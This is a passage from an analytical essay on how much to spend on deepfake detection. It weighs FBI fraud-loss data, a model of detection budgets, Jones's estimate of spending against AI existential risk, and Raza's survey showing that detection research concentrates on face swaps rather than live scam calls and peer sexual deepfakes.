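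Financial losses are also a poor measure of some of the worst harms. In 2025, the FBI received 214 complaints that involved both AI and crimes against children, with total losses of $9,866. A break-even test based on financial losses would give almost no weight to preventing these crimes. A government could put a value on such harm, as courts do when they award damages, but there is no agreed figure for the harm of being the subject of a sexual deepfake at school.

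There is even less evidence on the losses that detectors prevent. Banks know which calls their detectors flag, but a flag doesn't always prevent a theft, because an employee might have stopped the payment anyway. A bank could measure the effect by installing a detector in half its call centres, chosen at random, and comparing losses after a year. Regulators could ask several banks to do this and publish the combined result without naming them, which would do more to settle the argument about spending than another market forecast.

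### What a full calculation looks like

An economist has attempted the whole calculation for a much larger danger, that AI could kill a large share of humanity. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a country should pay to reduce that risk. According to a column in the Indian newspaper DT Next, Jones admits in the paper that the question at first seemed "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics".

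The argument starts from the value American policymakers place on a life, around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of the model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

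One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion. Jones's argument doesn't support spending that much on detectors, because forged videos and cloned voices don't threaten human survival. The method is still useful because it requires estimates of the harm, its probability, and how much each extra dollar reduces it. Jones has to guess how effective the spending would be, and so would anyone setting a budget for detection.

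In a simple version for detection, let H be the most that detectors could ever save in a year, x the yearly budget, and k a number that describes how quickly extra money stops helping. Suppose savings follow

S(x) = H × (1 − e^(−x/k))

The last dollar then saves (H/k) × e^(−x/k). Setting this equal to one dollar gives the best budget:

x = k × ln(H/k)

If k is $100 million, spending $100 million achieves 63% of the possible savings. The best annual budget is then about $161 million if H is $500 million, $41 million if H is $150 million, and zero if H is $100 million or less. The FBI's figures are compatible with any of these values of H, since AI-related losses were $893 million but nobody knows what share of them a detector could stop.

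### Is the total too small?

Spending more on defences is probably worthwhile for cheap projects that serve many people. TrueMedia.org's free service and test collection cost $2.7 million in 2024, so a similar project would break even by preventing 0.3% of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. It would also help reporters and voters in ways that fraud statistics don't measure. A regular public test of detectors would cost less than such a service and could stop thousands of schools and companies from buying products that don't work.

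The evidence is too weak to say whether a programme of $50 million or more would be worthwhile. That depends on whether its detector would reach the calls and payments where fraud happens. A bank can already buy a detector itself if it expects to save money, so public spending is easier to justify where the savings go to someone other than the buyer, such as the receiving bank in the British refund example. A government could reasonably start with a smaller programme, measure the losses it prevents, and expand it if further spending still looks worthwhile.

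### Is the effort going to the wrong harms?

In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026), of the Vector Institute in Toronto, argues that what researchers work on matters more than how much they do. Raza believes that researchers prepared for faked videos of politicians while criminals and school bullies found other uses for the technology.

Raza collected 13,159 records from a database of academic papers using 40 keyword searches. Filters for topic, quality, citations and year left 3,124 papers, of which 438 were from major venues or were widely cited preprints. A program then sorted these 438 by the words in their titles and abstracts. It put 49 outside the named threats, including surveys and work on watermarks or provenance. The other 389 dealt with detection methods:

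| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Face swaps and talking-head videos, labelled "public-figure" | 276 | 71.0% |
| Cloned or synthetic voices | 111 | 28.5% |
| Sexual images made by peers without consent | 1 | 0.3% |
| Fakes spread through messaging apps | 1 | 0.3% |
| Live calls and streams | 0 | 0% |

Nearly all the voice papers tested detectors on stored recordings, so they give little evidence about whether a detector could warn someone during a call. Raza also classified 13 widely cited benchmarks, the shared test sets researchers use to compare detectors. Ten used faces and three used audio or video with sound. None covered sexual images made by peers or imposed the time limits of a live conversation.

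The label "public-figure" is too narrow for what the program counted. Raza's table describes only two of the ten face benchmarks as showing public figures or celebrities. Three used actors, and the other five are general collections of faces. Detectors trained on paid volunteers aren't specifically for protecting public figures. It would be more accurate to say that 71% of the papers concern manipulated faces, which still leaves almost no research on live calls and intimate images.

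Nobody checked a sample of the program's labels by hand, though a few days of this would have resolved much of the doubt about them. Raza defends the labels on the grounds that the program resolved every tie against the face category, so close calls count against Raza's argument. The program also gave low-confidence labels to only 7.8% of the 438 papers. Face research would still come first if all of those were moved out of the face category, with about 62% of the 389, and under a harsher test Raza describes, which leaves roughly half. The near-zero counts are less reliable, because the sample includes few papers from conferences on computer security and the design of technology, where researchers are more likely to discuss victims and platforms.

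The evidence on harm is more uneven. Raza cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse material. Its analysts assessed 13 AI-made abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The rise is alarming even if some of it came from analysts searching harder. Raza also describes sexual deepfakes at more than 500 South Korean schools, with thousands of victims. One of the two news reports cited for this gives a much lower education ministry count in its headline, 799 students and 31 teachers, though official counts of such abuse are bound to miss people.

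The FBI's data don't support Raza's claims about fraud. Raza writes that the FBI has flagged synthetic media in complaints since 2022, that these complaints have grown more than tenfold, and that the losses run into billions. But in its comparison of complaints from people over 60, the FBI notes that it did not record an AI label in 2023 or 2024. That leaves one year of data, which can't show a trend. Reported losses that year were $893 million for all uses of AI, including only $5 million from calls that imitated a relative in distress. Voice cloning may still be growing as fast as Raza believes.

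Raza finds no documented case of a deepfake video deciding a national election in 2024. Journalists and ordinary users, rather than detectors, exposed most of the political fakes that appeared. Raza accepts that a worse election could still come and argues only that the next research dollar should go elsewhere. This is a fair answer to people who want to keep preparing, but it doesn't show how much good the dollar would do there, and detectors may do little to reduce even a large harm.

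Sexual deepfakes made by classmates are the clearest example of a harm where detection does little to help. The girl in the picture already knows it's fake, and so do many of the people sharing it. She needs the image taken down and kept down, which platforms can do by matching copies against a list of known files. Raza largely agrees, and proposes tools that would run on a victim's own device and connect to existing support services. The fact that there are almost no papers on detecting these images may therefore be less of a failure than it looks, unless nobody is paying for takedown services either.

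Raza gives three reasons why researchers haven't changed course. First, they inherit benchmarks, and a paper that reports results on a famous one is easier to write and review. Second, the most harmful material is the hardest to study. Researchers can't share intimate images of victims and can't legally collect child abuse material, whereas face videos are plentiful. Third, funders hear more about a fake of a president, which makes headlines around the world, than about thousands of scam calls that become a line in an annual report. All three reasons are plausible, though Raza doesn't test how much each contributes. The third matches the way donors paid for detectors before elections and then lost interest.

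Investors, however, have made different choices from academics. Reality Defender scans live calls for banks, and Modulate raised more in one round than any other detection company in the 2026 figures. There is little public research on live voice fraud, but there is private money for detecting it, at least when the victim is a bank's customer. Neither investors nor academics have done much for people who receive scam calls at home or for victims of sexual deepfakes. A funder who wanted to correct the balance should start with these people, and be willing to pay for takedown and support where a detector wouldn't help.

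### Is upkeep neglected?

The evidence is strongest here, at least for free tools. The Turing Institute's detector caught about 35% fewer fakes when they were made with techniques about six months newer. Suppose a new detector prevents $30 million of losses in its first six months, then loses 35% of its remaining effect every six months. It would prevent about $70 million of losses over two years. If three rounds of retraining at $3 million each kept it at full strength, it would prevent $120 million. The $9 million spent on retraining would save about $50 million, or about $5.50 for each dollar.

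The decline may not continue at a steady rate, but retraining would still give a good return even if the true loss were half as large. A new project with a similar return would be hard to find, because its cost would also include building the detector.

Many benchmarks are also out of date. Eight of the 13 in Raza's table date from 2021 or earlier, before the current generation of image and video systems reached the public. The table lists widely cited benchmarks, which favours older ones, but researchers still use them to compare their work. A detector can improve on a 2019 test set while getting worse at recognising current fakes.

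Subscriptions and BitMind's token rewards pay for retraining, but TrueMedia.org's test collection and DARPA's free software have no comparable income. A funder with a few million dollars a year could probably do the most good by paying to refresh a test collection and retrain an existing free detector every six months.
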